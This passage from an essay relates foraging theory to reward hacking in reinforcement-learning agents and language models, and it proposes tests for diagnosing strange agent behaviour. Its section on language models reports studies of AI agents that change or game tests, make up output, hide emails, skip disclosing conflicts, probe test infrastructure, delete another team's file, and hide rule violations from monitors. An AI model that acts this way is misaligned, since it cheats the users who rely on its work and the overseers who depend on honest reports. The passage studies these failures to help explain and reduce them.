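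People seem to take refilling into account. In *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior*, Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck (2021) gave players a few sites that refilled at different speeds. When players could choose where to go, they visited the fast-refilling sites more often and left sites while more reward remained. A model that included the state of the other sites explained their decisions better than the average reward rate alone.

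Fast refilling can cause a different problem by removing the reason to explore. In Kilpatrick and El Hady's model, a forager that has found a rich patch compares returning there with trying an unknown one. If the patch recovers quickly enough, returning is always better. With ten patches, four of them rich, such a forager would discover only 2.2 on average before it stopped exploring. The boat in CoastRunners had a similar reason to stay in its lagoon.

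### Food, water, sleep and predators

In all of these tasks, the forager needs only one thing and nothing is trying to eat it. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built a harsher world called ForageWorld. It is a grid of 96 by 96 squares with lakes, predators and cows for food. New cows spread out from fixed points, so an agent that eats the ones nearby has to go elsewhere for a while. The agent sees only the squares around it and has to eat, drink, sleep and stay alive. Its reward at each step is

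0.1 × (1 + health + food + drink + energy),

where each term in the brackets counts as +1 if that level is above 5, −1 if it is below 5, and 0 if it is exactly 5. An agent with all four levels above 5 earns 0.5 points per step, and one with all four below 5 loses 0.3.

Once this agent's food level is above 5, eating more only builds up a reserve, so it has little reason to maximise its rate of intake. Skilled agents ate only about once every 95 steps and spent about a quarter of their time asleep, typically in corners, where they met fewer predators. An agent that sits still in a corner may therefore be following a strategy that suits the environment.

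Simmons-Edler and colleagues also found that agents tended to revisit food patches where they had seen more cows and eaten less often, and to avoid those where they had met more predators. Under a model that counted only food, this avoidance could easily look like an error. The researchers didn't calculate the best time to leave a patch, so we can't say how close the agents came to it. The calculation would have to include hunger, thirst, tiredness and danger.

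Early in training, the agents stayed near their starting point for long periods without moving, which the researchers called "fishing". After about 20,000 rounds, a little under halfway through training, they abruptly began to travel further, balance food against water and make more tools. They survived much longer this way, though the reward and the rules had not changed. Someone who stopped training a third of the way through might have mistaken fishing for a strategy that suited a dangerous world.

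Agents also need memory to forage well in ForageWorld. When the researchers removed the part of the network that carries information from one step to the next, the agents got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, they circled because they couldn't remember where they had been.

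## Language models that cheat on tasks

Agents built on large language models work on tasks that people describe in words, such as repairing a program or summarising articles. Software called a checker often decides whether the result passes. Some agents satisfy the checker without doing the task, which is gaming in the same sense as the CoastRunners boat's circling. Foraging theory explains behaviour by the gains and losses of each option. Applied to honest work and shortcuts, this reasoning predicts some of the cheating researchers have measured, but it fails in several places.

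### Eight opportunities to cheat

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users don't want.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a rating link less often with rude customers than with friendly ones |
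| Data entry | Making up a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, although one test expects a wrong output |
| Coding, hard problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer that will supposedly score highly |
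| Multiple choice, choice of action | Picking a harmful action that supposedly earns a high reward |

Two of these measures include a control. An agent that forgot the rating link would forget it with friendly customers too, so the researchers counted only the difference between the two groups. In the email setting, they compared the rival's email with one the agent had no reason to hide, which recommended a different Slack assistant.

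Every frontier model tested gamed the evaluation at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. All six models tested at two levels of reasoning effort cheated more at the higher level, though for three the difference was within the margin of error. Forbidding the specific shortcut lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In practice, developers could rarely write such a precise instruction, because they would have to know the shortcut in advance.

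### Tests that no correct answer can pass

When an agent passes a test, it can be hard to tell whether it cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written specification. They told agents to follow the specification, so any agent that passed must have violated it. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible repairs to real software projects, but only 2.9% of a similar set of self-contained programming problems.

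Stricter instructions reduced cheating. In another set of programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time under strict ones, which told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The strict instructions were less effective for OpenAI's o3, which still cheated 33% of the time.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment with 20 small coding tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. The three models that cheated disclosed the conflict clearly in only 27% of episodes, although they recognised it in their reasoning in 95%.

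The instructions in this experiment were ambiguous. They asked the agent to follow the specification, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Ozer and Nti later added one sentence giving the specification priority over any test that contradicted it, and tried seven models with the new instructions. None of them cheated in any of 280 episodes. Under the original instructions, the models probably thought that passing the tests was the user's main goal, but this doesn't explain why they so rarely mentioned the conflict between the tests and the specification.

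### When a shortcut pays

A simple model can show when cheating earns more than honest work. Suppose that a pass is worth 1 point and an agent has three options. It can work honestly, which succeeds with probability p and takes effort worth e points. It can stop and report a problem, for which it earns b. Or it can take a shortcut, which passes the check with probability q, takes effort f and loses L points if it fails the check. The shortcut is the best option when

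q − (1 − q)L − f > B,

where B is the larger of p − e and b. Solving for q gives

q > (B + f + L) / (1 + L).

Even if a training reward includes no penalty for effort, a limit on the length of an attempt has an effect similar to such a penalty, because a long honest attempt may run out of time. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the shortcut takes no effort and that stopping earns nothing.

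| Task | p | e | Value of the best honest option | q needed with no penalty | q needed if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 0.05 | 0.90 | Over 90% | Over 95% |
| Hard | 30% | 0.20 | 0.10 | Over 10% | Over 55% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0.20 | 0 (stop) | Over 0% | Over 50% |

The cost-benefit model predicts more cheating on harder tasks because shortcuts become more attractive as honest work becomes less productive, just as seeds in the prey model are worth eating only when beetles are scarce. It predicts less cheating when checks are stricter, if they catch more shortcuts without rejecting more honest work. Rewarding an agent for reporting a problem should also reduce cheating, but only on tasks where honest work is unlikely to succeed.

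In this model, if a pass is worth V points instead of 1, honest work earns Vp on average and the shortcut earns Vq, before subtracting effort and penalties. Raising the stakes should therefore increase cheating wherever the shortcut is more likely to pass than honest work.

### Harder tasks

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of the first prediction in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They planted shortcuts in text-based games and automatically recorded when an agent used one. They then made three puzzles harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, while keeping the same kinds of shortcut available. For most language models and puzzles, cheating increased steadily with difficulty. Making the puzzles harder mainly lowered the chance of honest success, so this result is good evidence for the model behind the prediction.

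Other studies give weaker support. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 tasks and found that more of the models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks. This is only a correlation, and the harder tasks may also have had more loopholes.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, and its judges classed 57.1% of the submitted solutions as reward hacking. The rate fell as the datasets grew, and the researchers think this is because a larger dataset makes an honest solution easier to find. But the rate was only 16.3% on a task whose data contained no signal to learn from. Honest work can't succeed there, so if the researchers are right, agents should have cheated more than on other tasks, unless the shortcut was also harder to find or use.

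The ImpossibleBench result does not necessarily contradict the model, even though agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Similarly, the easy coding problems were among the three settings where Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the most gaming, and the hard ones were not. In ImpossibleBench, the altered tests make honest success impossible, so p is zero whatever the task's original difficulty. That difficulty can affect only how much effort the shortcut takes and how likely it is to pass. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent may have to understand a large program even to cheat on its tests. If so, the model predicts less cheating on hard tasks, as they found.

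This explanation came after the result, and it assumes the agents recognised that the task was impossible. An agent that hadn't noticed the contradiction might still judge its chances by how hard the problem looked.

Agents may also revise their estimate of their chances of success as they work. Allowing several submissions in ImpossibleBench raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, perhaps because failed attempts made honest success look less likely. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and Stein (2026) looked for signs of this inside three models. Using everyday stories without cheating, they found a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger as failures accumulate. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, this pattern strengthened over the turns before a model cheated. Weakening it moderately made the model Qwen cheat less, but weakening it further made Qwen interpret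 failing tests as passing.

The pattern could be part of how a model represents that honest work is unlikely to succeed, which would fit the cost-benefit account. But the pattern can't fully explain cheating, because in another model, GPT-OSS, it distinguished runs with cheating from honest successes but not from honest failures.

### Stricter checks and clearer instructions

Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench reduced cheating to almost zero but also reduced honest performance on the original tasks. The measure counts only cheats that pass the tests, so the drop doesn't show that agents stopped trying to cheat. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved more of their honest performance and prevented some of the cheating. It worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing tests.

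*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. A cost-benefit account can explain both changes, because a warning makes the named shortcuts less attractive. Four models cheated more after being told not to, which this account can't easily explain.

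Several other results don't fit the model. Ozer and Nti told some agents that a human auditor would review every change, and found no reliable effect on cheating. Threats of shutdown and criticism for repeated failure had no reliable effect either, although the tasks were impossible and the model predicts that higher stakes increase cheating. Roth and colleagues also found that threats made little difference, and that Claude and Gemini cheated less under stress.

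*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most awkward evidence. It describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the shared record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% did. Most agents also copied cheats labelled "rejected", even though that label should have lowered their estimate of q. The outcome had some influence, since nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but imitation seems to account for much of the behaviour.

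Letting models stop partway through a task reduced cheating much more in some models than in others. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a human and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the option to stop greatly reduced gaming by models from OpenAI and xAI, while other models showed no change or a slight increase.

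Together, the experiments suggest that how an agent interprets its instructions matters at least as much as its chance of being caught. Ozer and Nti's extra sentence changed which result the user seemed to want, but it didn't alter the tests or add a penalty, so p, q and L stayed the same. However, instructions don't reliably prevent cheating. In BAITBENCH, a rule about valid solutions reduced reward hacking by only about six percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more often with the rule than without it.

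### Trained in one environment, used in another

The boat in CoastRunners circled under the same reward that had trained it, so anyone with the game could check whether circling scored well. A language model in use usually receives no reward, even for passing a test, because its developers have finished training it. Telling the model that it "will be rewarded" may affect what it does but doesn't add to any score.

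During training, by contrast, models earn real rewards, which can reinforce cheating (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*). The values of p, q and L that shaped the agent's behaviour are therefore those of its training environment, which may be very different from where people use it.

Suppose a checker in training passed 80% of shortcuts on hard tasks, where honest work was worth 0.1 points. With no penalty for rejected shortcuts, cheating earned eight times as much. The agent is then deployed at a company whose reviewers reject 95% of shortcuts. Honest work is now the better choice, but the agent gets no reward from which to learn this and may continue to cheat. This might also explain why Ozer and Nti's auditor had no reliable effect. If nothing similar had affected the models' rewards, training would not have taught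 them to respond to it.

The terms used for the boat have to change, because without a written reward, a deployed agent has no optimality gap and its policy can't be environment-rational in deployment. We can ask whether the policy was close to optimal in training, but usually only the developer has the records needed to answer. Cheating in deployment might come from a training reward that favoured it, from a sound reward that the model learned badly, or from habits that worked well in training but cause trouble on unfamiliar tasks.

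Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning gives some evidence about its role in cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first to reason, wholly or partly with reinforcement learning. The second model gamed the evaluations more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The training data included coding problems, so the larger increase in coding fits the idea that models carry over behaviour that earned rewards in training.

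But the later models were also more capable, and some of the earlier ones couldn't get far enough in the complicated settings to cheat. Without access to the training runs, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the cheating came from training that had rewarded it and how much from the general style of reasoning that training produces. They cite more direct evidence for Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose habit of writing code to suit particular tests Anthropic attributed partly to training that had rewarded it.

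Penalising cheating in training may not solve the problem. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Let M be the reward for the mission, P the penalty and d the chance of detection. If breaking the rule raises the chance of success from p to s, it pays when

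(s − p)M > dP.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for completing a task and loses 50 if the monitor catches it violating a rule. If it succeeds 40% of the time without the violation and 90% of the time with it, the violation gains 5 points on average before penalties. Violating the rule therefore increases the agent's expected reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in ten. If the agent learns to avoid detection, the penalty becomes less effective, and more training can then make the agent less safe, as Baum warns.

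Baum adds that an agent able to recognise safety training could learn to follow the rules only during that training, as Avida's organisms stopped copying themselves only in the test environment. Hu and colleagues instead propose confining what the model learns from detected cheating to a set of parameters that they remove after training. This prevented some cheating that their monitors had missed, but they have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

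Cheating also occurs outside controlled tests, but nobody knows how often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents, and its classifier labelled 217 of the 3,607 complaints (6%) as reward hacking. They are unverified, and people rarely post about agents that worked properly, so that share doesn't measure how often agents cheat.

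### Different models on the same tasks

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated while completing ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results, including the highest rate.

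| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order at the top is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance. All the models faced the same scenarios, so the environment alone can't explain that difference, just as it couldn't explain which agents camped in Capture the Flag.

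The figures don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest in general or that Gemini 3.8 Flash has made a better calculation. One model may cheat less because it can do the work honestly and so has less to gain from a shortcut. Others may have had different rewards in training, interpreted the instructions differently or detected that they were in a test. Some scenarios also don't involve fooling a checker. In one, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using.

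Roth and colleagues also measured how often each model won without cheating, which partly tests the first of these explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest honest win rate (58.3%) and Gemma 4 31B the lowest (39.6%), but they cheated at similar rates, in 9.5% and 9.0% of runs. GLM-5.1 had an honest win rate close to Claude's (56.9%) but cheated in 25.9% of runs. Differences in honest ability therefore can't explain much of the variation in cheating rates in that test.

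General capability doesn't explain cheating well either. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models usually cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear trend with capability in cybersecurity tests and concluded that the details of training matter substantially. Gray Swan's results are compatible with this, since models from the same company differ widely. None of these tests identifies which details are responsible.

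How models rank by frequency of cheating depends on the kind of shortcut available. In Roth and colleagues' games, Grok 4.1 Fast read a planted solution in 56.3% of runs but never tampered with its opponent's instructions. GPT-5.4 never read the solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of runs. A model's statements about cheating are also a poor guide to whether it will cheat. When Ozer and Nti asked GPT-5.6 about workplace dilemmas, it never endorsed a shortcut, yet it cheated in 86% of their coding episodes.

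## How to test which explanation fits

Evidence about simpler agents is easier to get than a language model's training records, but it varies a lot in strength.

| Agent | What it did | Best policy for the written reward? | What the designers wanted? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on the simulated highway | Stopped on the ramp | Better than merging, optimum unknown | No | Separate scores for average speed and commuting time |
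| Mountain Car | Turned its engine off | No | No | Much higher scores are possible, and more varied exploration reached them |
| PolyWorld's "cannibals" | Stayed among relatives | No written reward | No | Static colonies vanished once parents had to supply their children's energy |
| CoastRunners boat | Circled a lagoon | Better than finishing, optimum unknown | No | Circling outscored any normal completion of the course |
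| Capture the Flag agents | Camped in the opposing base | Unknown | Probably | The kind of agent that camped captured more flags, but nobody tested camping alone |
| NetHack entries | Stayed on the top levels | Only among programs too weak to win | No | The contest's scoring rule and the organisers' account |
| Wolf | Ran into a boulder | Almost certainly not | No | Arithmetic on the rewards, and success after longer training |
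| Jueng's agent, pit worth +5 | Jumped into a pit | No | No | Exact calculation |
| Jueng's agent, pit worth +20 | Jumped into a pit | Yes | No | Exact calculation |
| DeepMind's patch foragers | Left patches late | Nearly | Nearly | The discount factor accounted for 94% of the delay |
| Language models on impossible tasks | Passed the tests | Unknown | No | Nobody could pass without breaking the specification |

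Only the five-by-five grid has an exact answer in the third column. The behaviour alone didn't show which explanation was right in any of these cases. Five tests can narrow down the explanation, and a hypothetical robot that stands still can illustrate all of them.

A grower trains the robot in a simulated greenhouse to catch beetles. The floor covers 1,000 square metres and holds 100 beetles, and the simulator replaces each one the robot catches. The beetles walk in random directions at about 3 metres per minute. The robot catches any beetle that comes within half a metre, can't sense beetles farther away, and can drive at up to 4 metres per minute. It earns 1 point per beetle and loses points for motor use in proportion to its speed, up to 18 points per hour. An episode lasts one hour, with no discounting. After training, the robot parks in the middle of the floor and stays there.

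### Measure the optimality gap

By the encounter formula, the parked robot catches 18 beetles an hour. At full speed it would catch 30, but the motor penalty would reduce its score to 12. Every speed in between also scores below 18, so standing still is better than searching at any constant speed.

Another route might do better still, so the grower needs an upper limit on the score. Even if every beetle walked straight at the robot, they would approach each other at no more than 7 metres per minute. That would give at most 42 beetles an hour, or 24 points after the penalty. Driving more slowly would lower this limit, so no policy can average more than 24 points an hour as long as the beetles stay evenly spread. The parked robot therefore earns at least three quarters of the best possible score.

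Proving that an agent is not optimal is much easier than proving that it is, because it only takes one policy that scores higher, even a few lines of hand-written code. Proving that an agent is close to optimal requires an upper limit on the score, like the 24 points here, and researchers rarely have a useful one for large problems. Value iteration worked in Jueng's small grid but is impractical in the greenhouse, where 100 beetles can each be on any of 1,000 square metres, giving 10³⁰⁰ possible arrangements. For most agents, the most that researchers can justifiably claim is that nobody has found a better policy.

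An upper limit can also reveal a fault in the simulator. If the robot earned 45 points an hour, the grower should suspect a bug, such as new beetles appearing right beside the robot.

The test fails if the benchmark leaves out something that matters, such as the discount factor or the slow refilling of a food patch. Published work often doesn't include enough detail to calculate a benchmark. Of ten papers on self-driving cars that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and what ends an episode. Eight of the ten added rewards to guide learning, and only three of those eight reported their trained cars' return. Without the return, readers can't easily tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from a reward that penalized them too little.

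### Train longer, and from other starting points

If the robot stands still because it learned badly, better training should get it moving. The grower could train it for ten times as long and repeat the training with 20 random seeds.

Even if all 20 robots still ended up motionless, that would be limited evidence that the reward favours standing still, because the same trap could have caught them all, as the +5 pit did in Jueng's grid. A more informative test is to start some robots from a competent policy, such as a hand-written search route. If they keep searching and earn more than 18 points, standing still was a learning failure. If they gradually stop while their score rises from 12 to 18, the reward favours standing still. This second conclusion depends on the rise in score, because an unstable training algorithm can also make an agent abandon a good policy.

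More training can't separate a sound strategy from a misspecified reward, since in both cases the agent is already doing what the reward favours.

### Change one fact about the environment

The encounter formula predicts when the robot should start to move. Standing still and searching at full speed score the same when the beetles' speed u satisfies

u + 3 = √(u² + 16),

which gives 7/6, or about 1.2 metres per minute. The robot should search for slower beetles and wait for faster ones. The grower can write down predictions for several greenhouses, then train a new robot in each.

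| Greenhouse | Score for standing still | Score for searching | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 12 | Stand still |
| Beetles walk at 0.5 metres per minute | 3 | 6.2 | Search |
| Twice as many beetles | 36 | 42 | Search |
| Half as many beetles | 9 | −3 | Stand still |

These settings are far from the point where the prediction changes. At 1 metre per minute, searching would be only 0.7 points better, and small chance differences in training could determine what the robot did.

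The robot must be retrained in the changed greenhouse. If it is trained in the original and then moved to one with slow beetles, it may keep standing still out of habit, much as a language model may carry a habit from training into use. Even after retraining, the result can be ambiguous. Doubling the number of beetles makes rewards more frequent, so a robot that had failed to learn might start moving too. Slowing the beetles is a stricter test because a searching robot then catches fewer, yet the formula predicts that it will search.

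Changing one fact can also rule out an explanation, as when PolyWorld's "cannibal" colonies kept forming without any bodies to eat.

### Change the reward

The grower can also leave the greenhouse unchanged and halve the motor penalty. Searching then earns 21 points and standing still earns 18. If newly trained robots search, the penalty probably kept the first one still. If they don't, they are failing to learn the better policy.

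Here too, the grower has to recalculate the best policy each time. A new reward can change an agent's behavior without changing the best policy, as the +5 pit did.

Cutting the penalty until the robot looks busy would turn this test into a way of designing rewards. Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design, and all eight research teams that described their process to them had used it. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training time used for tuning, and researchers often train for longer once they have chosen a reward. Knox and colleagues do accept changing a reward when an agent's behaviour has taught the designers something about what they want.

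They found no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards and suggest that trial and error had already removed the obvious ones. Normal-looking behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a reward is sound.

### Score the behaviour on what people wanted

The other four tests concern the written reward, while this one concerns what the grower wants, which is healthy plants. Suppose that most of the damage comes from beetle larvae, which hardly move. Of every 100 plants, 50 survive without a robot, 55 with the parked robot and 80 with a searching one. The parked robot earns more points but saves fewer plants, so the reward is misspecified. If adult beetles did all the damage and the parked robot saved the most plants for the electricity it used, standing still would be a sound strategy.

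This test is only as reliable as its measure of what people wanted. An overhead camera might record a plant with eaten roots as healthy, just as human judges once approved a robot claw that only appeared to grasp an object. A good measure may also be too slow for training. Waiting six weeks to count the surviving plants is practical for comparing a few finished robots, but not for scoring millions of episodes.

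Knox and colleagues offer eight checks that need less information. Several rely on the fact that people can often say which of two runs is better even when they can't score either one.

| Check | Result for the greenhouse robot |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a method instead of an outcome? | Yes, because catching beetles is a means of saving plants |
| Does it rank runs differently from people? | Yes, standing still scores 18 and searching scores 12 |
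| Does it accept more risk than people would? | Yes, because knocking over a plant costs nothing |
| Does it encourage behaviour that people dislike? | Yes, standing still |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | Yes, larvae and damaged plants |
| Does it count anything twice? | No, but a bonus for healthy plants would overlap with the points for beetles |
| Did the designers tune it by watching agents learn? | Not yet |
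| Is the description of the task incomplete? | No |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing any of the last four is only a warning. For the fourth check, Knox and colleagues suggest editing a recorded run as little as possible to remove the unwanted behaviour. If the edited run scores lower, the reward probably has a loophole.

The risk check uses standing still as its reference point, since an agent can nearly always do nothing. If p is the chance of success at which acting and doing nothing are equally good, a driving reward accepts one crash per

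(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

The 0.5 is there because the crash happens halfway through the trip. If a car breaks even at a 99% chance of arriving and each trip is 10 kilometres, this gives one crash every 995 kilometres. People can judge that figure much more easily than a penalty of 990 points.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating rewards, but argues that some of these checks are impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving. It suggests that programs that generate dangerous traffic situations could be a first step towards automating them.

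### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

These tests start from a reward that the designers can read. Working backwards from behaviour to reward is much harder. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that an agent's behaviour is optimal and characterises all the rewards that would make it so. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is equally good. Standing still in the greenhouse would also be optimal under a reward for saving electricity, or for never touching a plant.

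If an agent is known to be optimal, watching it in enough different environments can settle the question, apart from details such as the reward's scale. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this assumption is crucial. They describe an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns a reward into a policy, so that

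p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. At least four pairs would explain the parked robot:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Points for beetles, minus the motor penalty | Finds the best policy |
| A point for doing whatever the robot in fact does | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| Zero everywhere | Stands still whatever the reward |
| The first reward with every sign reversed | Finds the worst policy |

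Watching the robot can't distinguish these pairs, because they all predict the same actions. Picking the simplest pair doesn't identify the right one either. A pair can't be much simpler than the policy it produces, and the second and third pairs are about as simple as possible because they add only a few instructions to a description of that policy. The fourth has the opposite reward to the first but is about as complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that choosing sensibly requires assumptions about what agents value or how they reason, which observation can't supply.

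Behaviour alone doesn't fully reveal an agent's reward, but anyone who can read a trained agent's reward can still measure its optimality gap. The problem remains for work on animals and on language models whose training rewards are secret. It also affects attempts to identify the intended objective, because designers' behaviour doesn't fully reveal what they want.

Foraging theorists use only a few currencies, but even these leave an observer plenty of choice. Suppose that the observer can't read the robot's code, and that staying switched on uses energy worth 6 points an hour. Per unit of energy spent, standing still earns 18/6, or 3, and searching earns 30/24, or 1.25. The observer could explain the parked robot equally well by the ratio of gain to energy or by the net rate of gain. With twice as many beetles, standing still would have the higher ratio, but searching would have the higher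 net rate. An observer who chooses a currency only after seeing what the robot does could explain either behaviour.

### The dispute over optimality explanations

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) argued that many features of animals are by-products, and that evolutionary biologists wrongly assumed each had its own advantage. They compared these features to spandrels, the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fit the spandrels so well that the spaces might seem to have been built for them, but any dome on round arches has such spaces. The crowds in PolyWorld's corners were partly a by-product of this kind.

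Gould and Lewontin's main complaint was that when one story about an advantage failed, biologists simply told another. As an example, they describe a study in which David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked the dummy and, less often, their own mates, but they attacked much less on the later visits. Barash's explanation was that a rival no longer threatens a male's paternity once the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might just have recognised the dummy. Showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid would have tested this.

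Other researchers repeated the study with a related species and found no such attacks on mates. They suggested that replacement mates were scarcer in that species, so aggression was too risky for males. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory is if no careful study can count against it.

In 1990, Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith defended optimality models as a way to test our understanding of the constraints on an animal, rather than to prove that natural selection produces optimal solutions. On this view, a failed prediction is useful because it shows that the modeller got a constraint wrong, or got the currency wrong, meaning the quantity the animal is assumed to optimize.

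This defends the method well but doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a modeller who always blames the constraints will never have to doubt the assumption of optimality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* treats Parker and Maynard Smith's article as an important example of the view that natural selection alone can largely explain how traits evolve. According to the entry, people who hold that view respond to a failed model by building another, whereas their critics would count the failure as possible evidence that natural selection isn't the explanation.

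The encyclopedia also describes a test, proposed by Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, that compares a model that includes only natural selection with one that adds other influences, such as chance. The simpler model passes if its numerical predictions are accurate and it fits different individuals equally well. After an extensive search, Orzack and Sober found only four published analyses with the information needed for this test.

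Trained agents are better suited to this kind of comparison because the main alternative to optimality is a learning failure, which designers can look for by rerunning the training. Checking individual cases matters here too. DeepMind's patch foragers had a small average error because larger errors in opposite directions offset each other.

Making a prediction in advance prevents people from choosing the currency to suit the result. Suppose that one account of the greenhouse robot gives a 95% chance to a particular result in each of five new greenhouses, and that another can accommodate either result and so gives each 50%. If all five predictions come true, the evidence favours the first account by

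(0.95/0.5)⁵ ≈ 25 to 1.

An account that someone devised after seeing the five results would also match them, but would deserve no such credit, because it could have been adjusted to match any other results.

### Match the repair to the fault

Each of the four explanations calls for a different response.

| Explanation | Repair | What it would mean in the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Sound strategy | Leave it alone | Adult beetles do all the damage, and waiting for them works best |
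| Learning failure | Improve the training | Searching would earn more, but the robot hasn't discovered this |
| Environment flaw | Mend the simulator and retrain | A bug makes new beetles appear beside the robot |
| Misspecified reward | Rewrite the reward | Larvae do most of the damage, but catching them earns nothing |

With the numbers used here, the robot's reward needs rewriting. If a searching robot would find ten larvae an hour and a parked one none, adding 1 point per larva raises the score for searching to 22, above the 18 for standing still. Anything over 0.6 points per larva would make searching score higher. Halving the motor penalty would also get the robot moving, but it would still get no points for catching larvae, and the penalty belongs in the reward if it reflects the real price of electricity. A bonus for movement would be worse than either change, because the robot could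 collect it by driving in small circles.

People can disagree about which part to fix. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the CoastRunners boat as having found a bug, which would make its circling the result of a flaw in the environment. But reappearing targets seem to be an ordinary feature of the game, and removing the lagoon would fix only one track.

### Guiding an agent without changing its goal

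If the fault is in the learning, designers can guide the agent with reward shaping, but this can easily create a new problem. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at a goal some way to its right. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step to the right. A step right now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain points forever by going back and forth. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

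Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode, each potential that one step adds is subtracted at the next. If the potential is zero once the episode ends, the discounted sum of all the extra rewards is

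F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀),

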